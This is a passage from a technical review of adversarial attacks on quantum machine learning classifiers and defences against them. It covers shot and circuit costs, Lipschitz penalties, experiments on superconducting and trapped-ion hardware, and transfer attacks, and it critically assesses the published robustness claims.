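The attack needs fewer shots than the update because it uses only the signs of the slopes. With 100 shots per circuit, the standard error of a slope of p is at most 0.035. The estimate of a slope of 0.1 then has the wrong sign about once in 400 attempts. For a slope of 0.02, the sign is wrong more than a quarter of the time, but an input with such a small slope contributes little to the attack. Cutting the attack to 100 shots per circuit reduces the total for the mixture from 380,000 to 254,000 shots per sample.

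The optimiser SPSA needs even fewer circuits. It shifts all angles at once in a random direction and estimates the slope in that direction from two circuits, however many angles there are. Montalbano and Banchi used it to tune their circuits, and they expect noisy hardware to require a stochastic method like this. However, its estimates are much rougher, which slows training when they are used in the update and does lasting damage when they are used in the attack, because the resulting adversarial examples are weak.

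Designs that load the data repeatedly need more circuits, because each use of an input requires its own pair. The PennyLane example by Wendlinger and Tscharke uses each of 256 pixels three times, so a single attack step would take 1,536 circuits.

### Why amplitude encoding is harder to attack on hardware

With amplitude encoding, the preparation circuit converts the 256 pixels into a long series of rotation angles, each of which depends on many pixels. Rescaling the pixel vector to length 1 also makes every amplitude depend on every pixel. Because no pixel is itself a gate angle, the parameter-shift rule does not apply to pixels directly. Lu and colleagues instead differentiated through their simulator.

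There is a substitute for hardware, although it is expensive. Before the rescaling, the output is a quadratic function of the pixels:

$$p\,\|x\|^2=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,x_i\,x_j ,$$

where the numbers Aᵢⱼ depend only on the trained circuit. For a quadratic function, comparing two points at equal distances on either side gives the exact slope, whatever the distance. So one can raise pixel i by any amount c, lower it by c, and measure the probabilities p₊ and p₋. If N₊ and N₋ are the squared lengths of the two altered pixel vectors, then

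$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{\|x\|^2}\left[\frac{N_+p_+-N_-p_-}{2c}-2x_i\,p\right].$$

This takes two circuits per pixel, plus one to estimate p. Seven attack steps on 256 pixels need about 3,600 circuits, compared with 140 in the angle-encoded example. Each circuit also needs a newly computed preparation circuit with a depth on the order of 256, whereas the angle-encoded attack changes only one gate.

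### What simulated training achieved

Lu and colleagues trained a ten-layer circuit on 20,000 clean images of digits and an adversarial version of each. After training, its accuracy on 2,000 test images was above 98% for both the clean and the attacked versions. No figure for an undefended circuit matches these conditions exactly. The closest are accuracies of 15.6% for two digits under a BIM attack with larger steps, and between 0% and 6.6% for four digits under targeted BIM attacks with the same steps.

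It's also unclear which digits the defended circuit had to distinguish. The paper's training, validation and test sets for digits 1 and 9 contain 14,835 images in total, too few for this experiment. Its four-digit task did use 20,000 training images, but a forty-layer circuit without any defence reached only 91.6% clean accuracy on that task, and a ten-layer circuit is unlikely to beat that by more than six points under adversarial training. The gain is large on any interpretation, but its exact size is unknown.

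A modest change in the circuit might explain it. The reported average fidelity for the targeted attacks with the same steps is about 0.94. In a two-class problem, the fidelity condition guarantees that every image at that fidelity keeps its correct label once the correct class has a probability of 0.74, or 0.82 if the reported fidelities are unsquared overlaps. Before any defence, the two-digit circuit gave a few randomly chosen images probabilities above 0.78, so it was already close to these values. Adversarial training may have done little more than raise the probabilities for clean images by several points. Longer ordinary training, or a loss that penalises low probabilities more heavily, might achieve the same with much less computation. Lu and colleagues do not report a comparison with either.

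They did compare adversarial examples with random noise as extra training data, and found that adversarial examples worked noticeably better, though they give no figures. This fits the geometry described earlier, since random noise contains little of the perturbation an attacker would use. They also report, again without figures, that the defended circuit does less well against attack methods not used in training. They expect it to resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones because of gradient masking.

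Montalbano and Banchi tested the cheaper variant, with one batch of examples, on a different kind of classifier. In a quantum kernel method, the circuit doesn't choose the label. It encodes two images as quantum states and measures their fidelity, which serves as a similarity score k. A classical algorithm, the support vector machine, then classifies a new image x by the sign of

$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i\,k(x_i,x)+b,$$

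where the sum runs over the training images, the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset b. The task was to tell medical scans of hands from scans of breasts, with 500 training and 100 test images of 16×16 pixels. One version of the ten-qubit circuit encoded all 256 pixels. A compact version encoded 80 numbers that kept more than 94% of the variation in the data.

The attack follows the gradient of f in small steps until f changes sign. It took fewer than 50 steps on the compact version and up to about 1,270 on the large one. The simulator made this practical. On hardware, one gradient for the compact version would need two circuits for every pair of one of the 80 inputs and a training image with a nonzero weight, or up to 80,000 circuits per step.

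They created 50 adversarial images for each version, added 41 to the training set and nine to the test set, and retrained.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Under attack before | Under attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, ten-layer circuit | 98% (digits 1 and 9) | above 98% | 15.6% (digits 1 and 9, larger steps) | above 98% |
| Montalbano and Banchi, 256 pixels | 99% | 100% | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
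| Montalbano and Banchi, 80 numbers | 100% | 100% | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Montalbano and Banchi's evidence only weakly supports their conclusion that adversarial training makes such classifiers robust. They tested the retrained model on nine images from an attack on the old model, and they report no attack on the retrained one. Since the attack stops as soon as the label flips, all 50 images lie just beyond the old boundary, and a slight shift of that boundary is enough to correct them. The retrained model classified all nine test images correctly, but with so few images its true success rate could be as low as 72% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). In a few cases the attack had visibly turned a hand into a breast, so the retraining included images whose labels a person might dispute. A better test would run the same attack on both models and compare how much it has to change each image.

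The classifier combines a quantum circuit with a classical support vector machine, and Montalbano and Banchi retrained only the support vector machine's weights. They kept the circuit's angles fixed, so a given pixel change moved the encoded state exactly as far as it had before retraining.

The same question arises in hybrid transfer learning, where a pre-trained classical network reduces a large image to a few features and a small quantum circuit classifies them. The network can turn a tiny pixel change into a large change in the features, and it will still do so if adversarial training updates only the circuit. If training updates both, any gain in robustness may come entirely from the classical network. To test whether the circuit itself has improved, one can attack the features directly, with the same limit on the perturbation before and after training. One can also replace the circuit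 with a small classical layer and repeat the procedure for comparison.

### How much more data it takes

A classifier can withstand attacks on its training data but fail under similar attacks on new data. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (Georgiou, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) cites a classical image network that reached 96% accuracy on its training images under attack but 47% on test images under similar attacks. The generalisation gap here is the test loss minus the training loss, both measured under attack. Theorems in this area give upper limits on the gap that are usually proportional to 1/√m for m training samples, so halving the limit takes four times as much data.

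The earlier paper by Georgiou and colleagues considers an attacker who alters the quantum state by at most ε in trace norm (twice the trace distance). For K equally frequent classes, the attack adds at most

$$2\epsilon\sqrt{K/m}$$

to the limit on the gap. With ε = 0.1, two classes and 1,000 samples, this is less than 0.01, which would make robustness almost free in terms of data.

However, the theorem applies only if the encoded states are so noisy that their smallest eigenvalue is at least ε/2. In d dimensions the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed 1/d, and it reaches that value only for the completely random state, which contains no data. For eight qubits, the theorem therefore covers trace distances of at most 0.004, while a fidelity of 0.94 corresponds to a trace distance of about 0.24. A second theorem drops this condition but adds a term that does not shrink as the amount of data grows.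 For eight qubits, this term already exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, at a trace distance of 0.022.

When the condition holds, adversarial training needs even less extra data than the theorem suggests. The loss in that paper is the probability of error. For a circuit that reads out a single qubit, the best attack raises this probability by exactly ε/2 on every training and test sample, so it doesn't change the gap between training and test loss. The paper's one-qubit simulation nevertheless shows a larger gap under attack, probably because of an error in the noise calculation. Depolarising noise of 0.05 gives one qubit a smallest eigenvalue of 0.025, but the paper uses 0.05. With the correct value, both simulated attacks are too strong to meet the condition.

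The 2025 paper by Georgiou and colleagues also covers pure states and attacks on the classical input. Its limit on the additional gap is proportional to

$$\frac{d_H}{\sqrt m}\;\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon}\big\|\rho(x)-\rho(x')\big\| ,$$

the dimension d_H of the quantum state space times the furthest that a permitted change can move the encoded state. From this they conclude that the encoding decides the matter. With angle encoding, the additional data requirement should vanish as the number of inputs grows, and with amplitude encoding it should grow at least linearly.

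The conclusion about angle encoding depends on an incorrect formula. For ten inputs that may each change by 0.1, the formula limits the movement of the state to 2 × 0.1¹⁰, or 0.0000000002. The actual movement is 0.62 in the same norm, twice the trace distance of 0.31 calculated in the previous section. The formula in effect multiplies the changes on the separate qubits together, although changing one qubit already alters the whole state. With the correct distance, the expression above is about 630/√m for ten inputs and roughly doubles with each further input. It therefore gives no useful limit for any realistic data set, and the theorem does not show that adversarial training with angle encoding needs little extra data.

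The simulations are consistent with the claim. They used four-layer circuits trained on 20 synthetic samples with FGSM attacks of strength 0.3. As the number of inputs rose, the gaps with and without attack converged for angle encoding and diverged for amplitude encoding. But the simulations do not rule out another explanation for the convergence. Angle encoding adds a qubit with every input, and the outputs of larger circuits can cluster around zero, which would shrink both gaps without improving the classifier.

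For amplitude encoding, the limit is valid but very loose. With 256 pixels and an attack of a tenth of the image's length, bringing the limit on the additional gap below 0.05 would take about a million images, ignoring constants. In the simulation, the difference between the two gaps levelled off as the number of inputs grew. Georgiou and colleagues acknowledge that limits of this type are not tight.

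None of these results shows how many images to collect, but a builder can estimate the number by training on a quarter, a half and all of the data and plotting the gap under attack for each. Adversarial copies of an image do not count as additional samples here, because they add no information about what the classes look like.

### Penalising sensitivity instead of generating attacks

Berberich, Fink and colleagues (2023), in *Training robust and generalizable quantum models*, take a route that needs no attack. They limit the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. In their circuits, gate j has the form

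$$e^{-i(w_j^{\top}x+\theta_j)H_j},$$

in which the weights wⱼ and the offset θⱼ are trainable and the fixed matrix Hⱼ determines the type of rotation. If the output f is the expectation value of a measured quantity M, a Lipschitz constant of the circuit is

$$L_\Theta=2\,\|M\|\sum_j\|w_j\|\,\|H_j\| .$$

The formula measures how far the weights can magnify a pixel change before it becomes a change of state. The training method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

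$$\frac1N\sum_{i}L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j\|w_j\|^2\,\|H_j\|^2 .$$

A classical computer can calculate the penalty and its gradient from the weights alone, so this method needs no more circuits than normal training. Training on the mixture of clean and adversarial data described above needs 260 extra circuits per sample.

The Lipschitz constant L_Θ also certifies robustness. If f(x) lies between −1 and 1 and its sign gives the label, no perturbation smaller than |f(x)|/L_Θ can change the label. The most heavily penalised circuit in the experiments had a Lipschitz constant of 3.67, so the guaranteed distance is at most 0.27, reached when |f(x)| = 1, and falls to 0.14 when |f(x)| = 0.5.

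Their test problem was to decide whether a point in a square of side 2 lies inside a circle that covers half the square. They trained three-qubit circuits on 200 points and tested them on 1,000. For each test point they drew 200 random perturbations and counted the point as correct only if the circuit classified all of them correctly. With λ = 0.5, accuracy was lower than without a penalty on unaltered points but higher at larger perturbations. With λ = 0.2, the circuit was more accurate than the unpenalised one at almost every perturbation size. Accuracy on unaltered points peaked at λ = 0.15, because a mild penalty also reduced overfitting. Random perturbations are a reasonable substitute for an attack here, since 200 samples cover a small two-dimensional square quite densely. For an image with 256 pixels, they would miss nearly every adversarial example.

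The method needs trainable weights in the encoding, because with a fixed encoding the formula contains nothing that training can change. In the same test, a circuit with a fixed encoding did worst of all at large perturbations. Berberich and colleagues conclude that trainable encodings are crucial for adjusting robustness. That holds for the formula, but a circuit's actual sensitivity can be far lower than the formula gives, and it also depends on the other angles. For ten inputs encoded once each by standard rotations and an output between −1 and 1, the formula gives 10, while the trace-distance argument from the previous section gives 1. Adversarial training also improved the circuit of Lu and colleagues, which had a fixed encoding.

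The penalty also treats all weights alike, whether or not an attacker could exploit them, whereas adversarial training acts on the particular changes that raise the loss. The two can be combined, since the penalty is just another term in the loss. *The interplay of robustness and generalization in quantum machine learning* (2025) repeats the comparison with λ at 0, 0.004 and 0.03, and again finds a lower Lipschitz constant and steadier predictions as λ rises. Like the earlier tests, these used noisy inputs, so it is still unknown how well the penalty holds up against an optimised attack on images.

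## Adversarial training on real quantum processors

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) reported the first adversarial training of a variational quantum classifier on hardware (*Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same defence to twenty qubits and measured the attack's gradients on the chip (*Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*). Jin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tried a different classifier instead of retraining an existing one (*Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor*). All three groups did part of the work on a classical computer.

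| | Ren and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 10, superconducting | 20, superconducting | 1, trapped ion |
| First training | Processor | Processor, as far as the description shows | Training accuracy given for simulation only |
| Attack on images | Gradients from a classical computer | Gradients measured on the processor | Classical search using output probabilities |
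| Defence | Retraining on the processor | Retraining, as above | New classifier, no retraining |
| Final test | Processor | Processor | Processor for two digits, otherwise simulation |

### Ten qubits and medical scans

The task was to tell scans of hands from scans of breasts, using 500 training and 100 test images of 16×16 pixels. Montalbano and Banchi later used the same task in their kernel experiment. Amplitude encoding would have required a long preparation circuit, so Ren and colleagues used interleaved encoding, which feeds in the pixels throughout the circuit. The circuit applies 26 layers of rotations to ten qubits, giving 260 angles. Each angle is the sum of a scaled pixel value and a trainable parameter. An image has only 256 pixels, so the remaining four angles use zero as the pixel value. CNOT gates entangle the qubits at four points in the circuit.

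The label depends on one qubit. Its readout ⟨σz⟩ is the share of shots that give 0 minus the share that give 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means "hand" and a negative value means "breast".

The classifier was trained on the chip with the parameter-shift rule. In each epoch the optimiser updated the 26 parameters of one qubit at a time, using 20 random images for each of the 10 qubits. Each epoch therefore required 2 × 26 × 20 × 10 = 10,400 circuits. After 20 epochs the classifier labelled 92% of the training images and 97% of the test images correctly.

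The attack on the images ran on a classical computer, which simulated the trained circuit and followed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This was probably because the attack would have needed too many circuits on the chip. A single gradient step would have taken 512 circuits per image, or 256,000 for all 500 training images, about as many as the entire retraining used (260,000 over 25 epochs).

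The researchers took 50 adversarial examples made in simulation and ran them on the chip, which misclassified every one. Ren and colleagues note that this transfer from simulation depends on good hardware, and the chip's gates had average errors of 0.08% for one qubit and 0.72% for two. An attacker who knows the trained angles therefore doesn't need a quantum computer to make such examples, as long as the circuit is small enough to simulate. The size of the attack is unknown because the published algorithm doesn't limit the total change to an image or give values for the number of steps and the step size.

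To train a defended model, the researchers computed one adversarial version of each training and test image, designed to fool the first model. They then reset the 260 parameters to random values and trained again on the chip, with ten clean and ten adversarial images per batch. Accuracy on clean and adversarial images rose together and approached 100% after about 25 epochs.

### Was the robust accuracy near perfect?

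This experiment achieved near-perfect robust accuracy only on the stored adversarial examples, which came from the old model before retraining began. The survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues reports the near-perfect accuracy without that restriction and wrongly describes the examples as generated during training.

The retrained circuit started from new random parameters, so the stored images are a transfer attack from a different model. The paper reports no attack on the new circuit itself. It also lacks a control circuit trained from new random parameters on clean images alone. Such a circuit might have resisted some of the old examples too, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adversarial training.

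The paper doesn't report a final accuracy over the whole adversarial test set either. In the first training run, each point on the test curve came from 50 randomly chosen images. If each point on the retraining curve also came from 50 images, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 94% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

Ren and colleagues call the retrained classifier "immune" in their main text. They also repeated the experiment with handwritten zeros and ones, training only 50 of the 260 parameters, and they conclude more cautiously in the supplement that the retrained classifier resists certain attacks better than the original did. That is also a fair summary of the evidence for the scans.

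The researchers did not retrain the classifier in the quantum-data part of the experiment, where it had to distinguish the thermal and localised phases of a ten-qubit system. The attack added small rotations to the qubits while the state was being prepared, and here the researchers did measure its gradients on the chip. It fooled the classifier on all ten of the localised states shown and on five of the ten thermal ones.

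### How many shots a margin needs

Retraining corrected the classification of one adversarial scan of a hand. The first model gave it a readout of −0.26, which means "breast", and the retrained model gave 0.18, which means "hand". This is a small test, and the attack differed slightly from the one used in retraining. It changed only the pixels of the hand, whereas the retraining examples had changes across the whole image.

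With S shots, the standard error of a readout z is √((1−z²)/S). For the readout to stand three standard errors from zero, the number of shots has to be

$$S=\frac{9\,(1-z^2)}{z^2}.$$

For z = 0.18 this gives 9 × 0.9676 / 0.0324 ≈ 269 shots. With that many shots, sampling noise alone produces the wrong label about 0.14% of the time, compared with about 3% for 100 shots.

| Readout (absolute value) | Probability of the chosen class | Shots for three standard errors |
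|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 27 |
| 0.26 | 0.63 | 125 |
| 0.18 | 0.59 | 270 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 890 |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 3,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 90,000 |

Readout errors raise the requirement from 270 shots to about 290, because correcting for them slightly amplifies the sampling noise. The chip read this qubit correctly 98.7% of the time when it was in state 0 and 97.9% of the time when it was in state 1.

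More shots make the label more certain but not more robust. A readout of 0.18 means a probability of 0.59 for the correct class, so a new attack has to lower that probability by only 0.09. The first model gave the wrong class a probability of 0.63, which is higher than the 0.59 the retrained model gives the correct class.

### An attack measured on the chip

Zhang and colleagues trained a twenty-qubit classifier to tell the handwritten letters Q and T apart. It has 181 trainable angles, 169 of which also encode one pixel each. It correctly classified 96% of the unperturbed test images.

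Measuring a full input gradient takes 2 × 169 = 338 circuits per image. To save circuits, they developed a localised version of FGSM:

1. Measure the full gradient on the chip for 20 images and average the absolute slopes.
2. Keep the 15% of pixels with the largest averages. These accounted for about 90% of the total.
3. For every further image, measure the slopes of those pixels only, and move each by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

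This cuts the number of circuits per image nearly sevenfold. The attack loses little strength, because the effect of an FGSM step depends on the sum of the absolute slopes, and about nine tenths of that sum remains on average. The method also leaves out pixels whose slopes are so small that noise would often give them the wrong sign.

The defence retrained the classifier with 200 adversarial images, which made up half of each training batch. The retrained classifier labelled 88% of clean images and 87% of adversarial ones correctly, so retraining lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. The description mentions no separate adversarial test images, so the 87% may include images used in retraining. In a second task, with twenty-qubit quantum states, accuracy reached 100% on both clean and adversarial inputs. This task was easier because the data set left a wide gap between the two classes.

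Zhang and colleagues explain the gain through the input gradient. For a small perturbation δ, the average of the clean and adversarial losses is approximately

$$L(x)+\tfrac12\,\delta\cdot\nabla_xL .$$

Training on the mixture therefore reduces the overlap between the perturbation and the gradient. If the attack is recomputed after every update, δ follows the current gradient, and training can reduce the overlap only by shrinking the gradient on the attacked pixels. With stored examples, δ is fixed, so training can instead change the gradient's direction, in which case the stored attack fails but a newly computed one may still work.

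The measurements point towards the second case. Across 200 images, sensitivity to the attack correlated strongly (0.86) with the alignment between perturbation and gradient, and retraining reduced that alignment. A perturbation computed for the retrained model would align with the new gradient on the selected pixels by construction, so the drop suggests that the perturbations still came from the old model or that the gradient had moved to pixels outside the selected 15%. In either case, an attack that recomputed the perturbation and chose new pixels could do better. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a patch against known attacks.

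They also report that their attack came within about 0.003 of the fidelity limit described earlier, above which no label can flip, and take this as a sign that it is nearly optimal. But they measured fidelity on the output qubit alone. If that qubit ends up as a plain mixture of 0 and 1, with probability p for the correct class, its fidelity with an even mixture is exactly ½ + √(p(1−p)), which is the limit. Any change that brings such a qubit to the boundary therefore meets the limit, even if the change to the image is far larger than necessary.

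### The comparison with a classical network

To compare models, Zhang and colleagues define a robustness score. They take the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), and divide its change under attack by the perturbation size to get a sensitivity S. The score is the average of 1/(1+e^S), so a model whose output does not change under attack scores 0.5. Adversarial training raised the chip's score on the letters from 0.0089 to 0.330. If every image were equally sensitive, these scores would correspond to a fall in S from 4.7 to 0.7.

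The classical network used for comparison had two hidden neurons and 167 parameters, and was trained on 9×9 versions of the same letters. Without adversarial training, the quantum classifier's score was more than 64 times higher than the network's. That ratio exaggerates the difference in sensitivity, because the score falls almost exponentially with the sensitivity S. If each classifier were equally sensitive on all images, the scores would correspond to sensitivities of about 4.7 for the quantum classifier and 8.9 for the network, a factor of less than two.

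They attribute the lead to noise in the processor, and their noise-free simulations indeed show no consistent quantum advantage. In ten comparisons between circuits and networks of similar size, each side won five. They contrast the simulated circuits' scores of 0.040 to 0.105 with the chip's 0.33, but the chip reached 0.33 only after adversarial training, which the simulated circuits apparently did not have. Before adversarial training, the chip scored 0.0089, lower than every simulated circuit.

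The classical scores do not match either. A network with the same 167 parameters scored 0.075 in the simulations, but the 64-fold lead implies a score of about 0.00014 in the main experiment. The simulated circuits had only three qubits, so they are an imperfect control for the chip, but a score that varies 500-fold for the same classical design can't support a claim about quantum robustness.

### What device noise does to the score

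The paper's noise model shows a more basic problem. It represents noise by multiplying every readout z by the same factor u, between 0 and 1. If an attack with a perturbation of half the pixel range moves a noise-free readout from 0.6 to −0.2, it moves the noisy readout from 0.3 to −0.1 when u = 0.5.

| | Readout before attack | Readout after attack | Change in logit | Score | Label after attack |
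|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.79 | 0.03 | Wrong |
| Noise, u = 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | Wrong |

Noise raises the score sixfold, but the attack succeeds with or without it. Noise that shrinks every readout by the same factor never changes a readout's sign, so with enough shots every adversarial example for the noise-free circuit also works on the noisy one. This helps to explain why adversarial examples generated in simulation also worked on the chip used by Ren and colleagues.

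An attacker who measures gradients on the device needs about four times as many shots to estimate slopes half as large with the same relative precision. An attacker with a simulator avoids this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is a form of gradient masking, and that the noisy circuit responds less to all changes, including the differences between letters. Real noise is also not perfectly uniform. For example, qubits tend to relax towards 0, which can shift the boundary and change some labels. A later section discusses whether deliberately added noise can serve as a defence.

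A fairer comparison would give both models the same images and measure the smallest pixel change that flips each label.

### A different classifier on a trapped ion

Jin and colleagues used a single barium ion as their qubit. Their baseline compresses each handwritten digit to a few numbers with principal component analysis, a classical method, and feeds these repeatedly into the qubit. In simulation, an attack cut the baseline's accuracy on the digits 0 and 1 from 99.6% to 45.1%.

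Their defence replaces the baseline with a convolutional classifier. Each small patch of the image sets the rotation angles of one qubit through trainable weights. The measured results form a smaller image, which a second layer processes in the same way. The published example has 49 qubits in the first layer and nine in the second, but no gates connect them, so a single ion can run each qubit's operations in turn. On the ion, this classifier correctly labelled 92% of clean images and 88% of attacked ones. The improvement comes from changing the model, without any adversarial training.

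The attack was a genetic algorithm. It started with 200 candidate images and, for up to 500 rounds, recombined and altered those that best balanced a high probability for the wrong digit against a small difference from the original. It needed only the classifier's output probabilities, and it changed pixels by 12.6% on average. Jin and colleagues chose it because they consider their classifier non-differentiable. Yet their formulas consist of weighted sums, rotations and measurement probabilities, all of which have gradients, so a white-box attacker could run PGD on a simulated copy. The paper also leaves unclear whether the attack on the new classifier used that classifier's own probabilities. The 88% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the new classifier's accuracy under attack.

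The four-point drop is too small to interpret, because with about 100 images in each set its standard error is also about four points. In noise-free simulation, the same classifier's accuracy fell by about eight points, from 98.3% to 90%. The drop on the ion looks smaller mainly because clean accuracy there was already lower.

Jin and colleagues also computed fidelity certificates for the 100 clean images. The ion mislabelled five of the 88 images that received one, which can happen because a certificate guarantees only that a label is stable.

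The results table has rows headed "quantum computer", but according to the footnotes, most of those figures come from a simulation with noise matched to the ion. The simulated figures include those for the three-digit task, where the convolutional classifier's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 78.1% under attack. All the baseline's figures in these rows are also simulated, so the two classifiers have not been compared on hardware.

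## Attacks carried over from other models and attacks by query

An attacker who cannot see inside a quantum classifier can submit adversarial examples computed on another model, or query the classifier and learn from its answers. Adversarial training trains a circuit against attacks computed on that same circuit, so it may help less against either approach. It may also be unnecessary, because several papers report that undefended quantum classifiers resist examples made for neural networks.

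### Transfer to undefended circuits

Lu and colleagues found that their four-digit quantum classifier only partly resisted adversarial examples computed on a convolutional neural network. The examples cut its accuracy from about 92% to between 51.6% and 66.4%, while the network's own accuracy fell below 1%. The quantum classifier's margins were thin, with a typical probability of only about 0.41 for the correct digit, so even a poorly aimed perturbation could flip many labels. Comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop caused by random noise of the same size would show how much of it comes from the attack's direction.

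In *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, West, Erfani and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable result with larger images and much deeper circuits. They simulated noise-free circuits with amplitude encoding, which fits the 784 pixels of a full-sized digit into ten qubits and the 3,072 values of a small colour image into twelve. Each layer rotates every qubit, then entangles neighbouring ones. With 200 layers, the ten-qubit circuit has 6,000 trainable angles. The classical networks were a small convolutional network with about a million parameters and ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with about ten million.

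| Data set (classes) | Convolutional network | ResNet18 | 200-layer circuit | 500-layer circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (10) | 100% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing (10) | 93.2% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR, ships or trucks (2) | 94.4% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Celeb-A, black hair or not (2) | 81.6% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 78.0% |

These are accuracies on clean images. The researchers then attacked 250 test images from each set with PGD, FGSM and AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that needs no tuning. They report the accuracies under attack only as curves. With 250 images, each plotted accuracy has a standard error of up to three percentage points, but the differences between the curves are much larger. The next table describes the PGD results, and the other two attacks gave similar ones.

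| Attack computed on | Convolutional network | ResNet18 | 200-layer circuit | 500-layer circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Falls quickly | Falls quickly | Mostly holds, even for changes above 0.2 per pixel | Not in the main comparison |
| 200-layer circuit | Falls | Falls | Falls quickly | Falls, but less |

Attacks thus transferred from the quantum circuit to the classical networks but hardly at all in the other direction. West and colleagues propose using this mismatch to detect attacks by flagging any input that a classical network and a quantum classifier label differently. In a test on 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean clothing images, the convolutional network and the 500-layer circuit disagreed on 736 of the attacked images and 227 of the clean ones. If one input in a hundred were an attack, only about 3% of the flagged inputs would be attacks. An attacker could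 also try to evade detection by computing the examples on a quantum circuit, which might lead both models to make the same mistake.

### Comparisons with other encodings

Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine*, tested whether the resistance extends to other quantum circuits. Their 16×16-pixel images show four simple shapes, such as a minus sign and a plus sign. They trained a small convolutional network, an amplitude-encoded circuit and the circuit from the PennyLane example, which loads every pixel three times with trainable weights. They also trained a "Fourier network", a classical model that adds sines and cosines of weighted pixel sums. A circuit that reloads its data computes a function of the same form, so the Fourier network is a natural stand-in for it.

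All four models had near-perfect clean accuracy. PGD examples computed on the Fourier network, with perturbations limited to 0.1 per pixel, lowered the reloading circuit's accuracy by about 50 percentage points. The amplitude-encoded circuit kept its high accuracy against examples from every other model. Examples computed on it also did not transfer to the other models, whereas such examples transferred well in the benchmark by West and colleagues.

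Wendlinger and colleagues also trained the reloading circuit with Berberich and colleagues' penalty on encoding weights, using strengths λ of 0.1 and 0.2. The penalty made the circuit more resistant to adversarial examples from the Fourier network and reduced the bound on the circuit's Lipschitz constant.

| Model | Bound after 20 epochs | Bound after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Reloading circuit, no penalty | 73.1 | 106.3 |
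| Reloading circuit, λ = 0.1 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Reloading circuit, λ = 0.2 | 13.5 | 11.8 |
| Fourier network | 25.4 | Not given |
| Convolutional network | 20.2 | Not given |

Without the penalty, longer training made the circuit easier to attack. Earlier tests of the penalty had used only noisy inputs, so this result is some evidence that the penalty also helps against optimised attacks on images. The penalty can also help an attacker, because examples computed on a penalised circuit fooled the Fourier network more often than those computed on an unpenalised one.

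Wu, Adermann and colleagues (2023), in *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning*, again found one-way transfer with amplitude encoding. Their classifiers identified how a transmitter had modulated a radio signal, given as 256 numbers. Adversarial examples made against a convolutional network mostly failed on the quantum classifier, while those made against the quantum classifier transferred well. The quantum classifier remained resistant with an approximate encoding that reduced the number of gates that load the signal from 973 to 155 and lowered accuracy by 3.7%.

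*RobQuNNs* (El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues, 2024) found no such resistance in quanvolutional networks, hybrid models in which a small quantum circuit processes one patch of the image at a time and a classical layer assigns the label. The five circuits tested ranged from no entanglement to entanglement between every pair of qubits, and none made the network especially resistant or vulnerable to adversarial examples from other models. Under white-box attacks on MNIST, however, the paper reports up to 60% higher robustness than a classical network, mainly for small perturbations.

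### Different features or a simpler function?

West and colleagues attribute the one-way transfer to the features each model learns. Perturbations computed on the classical networks look like fine-grained noise. Those computed on the quantum circuits make changes that look meaningful to a person, such as adding sleeves to a T-shirt, filling the gap between trouser legs or lightening a person's hair. Such changes move an image towards another class, so they should affect any competent classifier, whereas the noise exploits patterns that only the classical networks use.

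The pictures from Wendlinger and colleagues don't fit this account. Their amplitude-encoded circuit had the most scattered perturbations of the four models, so amplitude encoding does not by itself lead a circuit to learn meaningful features.

Lower clean accuracy is another possible explanation, because the images that a weak classifier gets right may be the easy ones, which lie far from any boundary. The Celeb-A results are only weak evidence against this. The circuits came within about two points of ResNet18's accuracy there, but only about 24% of the faces in that collection are labelled as having black hair. A classifier that always answered "no" would therefore score about 76%, unless the researchers balanced the classes, which they don't mention doing. The results from Wendlinger and colleagues are better evidence. Their amplitude-encoded circuit resisted transfer with near-perfect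 clean accuracy, so low accuracy cannot be the whole explanation.

The small number of parameters could also matter, although West and colleagues found that increasing the depth from 200 to 1,000 layers, and thus the number of angles from 6,000 to 30,000, had little effect on resistance. With amplitude encoding, however, each readout is a quadratic function of the pixels divided by the squared length of the image, and adding layers changes only the coefficients. A neural network with many nonlinear layers can compute far more complicated functions, and the two kinds of model may be most sensitive in very different directions. For a 784-pixel image, a perturbation unrelated to the circuit's gradient typically has only 1/28 of its length along that gradient.

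West and colleagues suggest that their circuits rely on "classically intractable" features. At this size that cannot be literally true, because an ordinary computer can evaluate the same function using one 784 × 784 matrix per class. They did not test a classical model of the same quadratic form, trained on the same images, as a control. If that model resisted the convolutional network's adversarial examples equally well, the resistance would come from the function's simplicity, not from quantum mechanics.

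### Adversarial training against transferred examples

West and colleagues also retrained the 200-layer circuit on images of digits and clothing. Half of each batch consisted of adversarial examples made with three PGD steps, with the change to each pixel limited to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

| Attack computed on | Change in the circuit's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Minor or negligible |
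| 500-layer circuit | Negligible |
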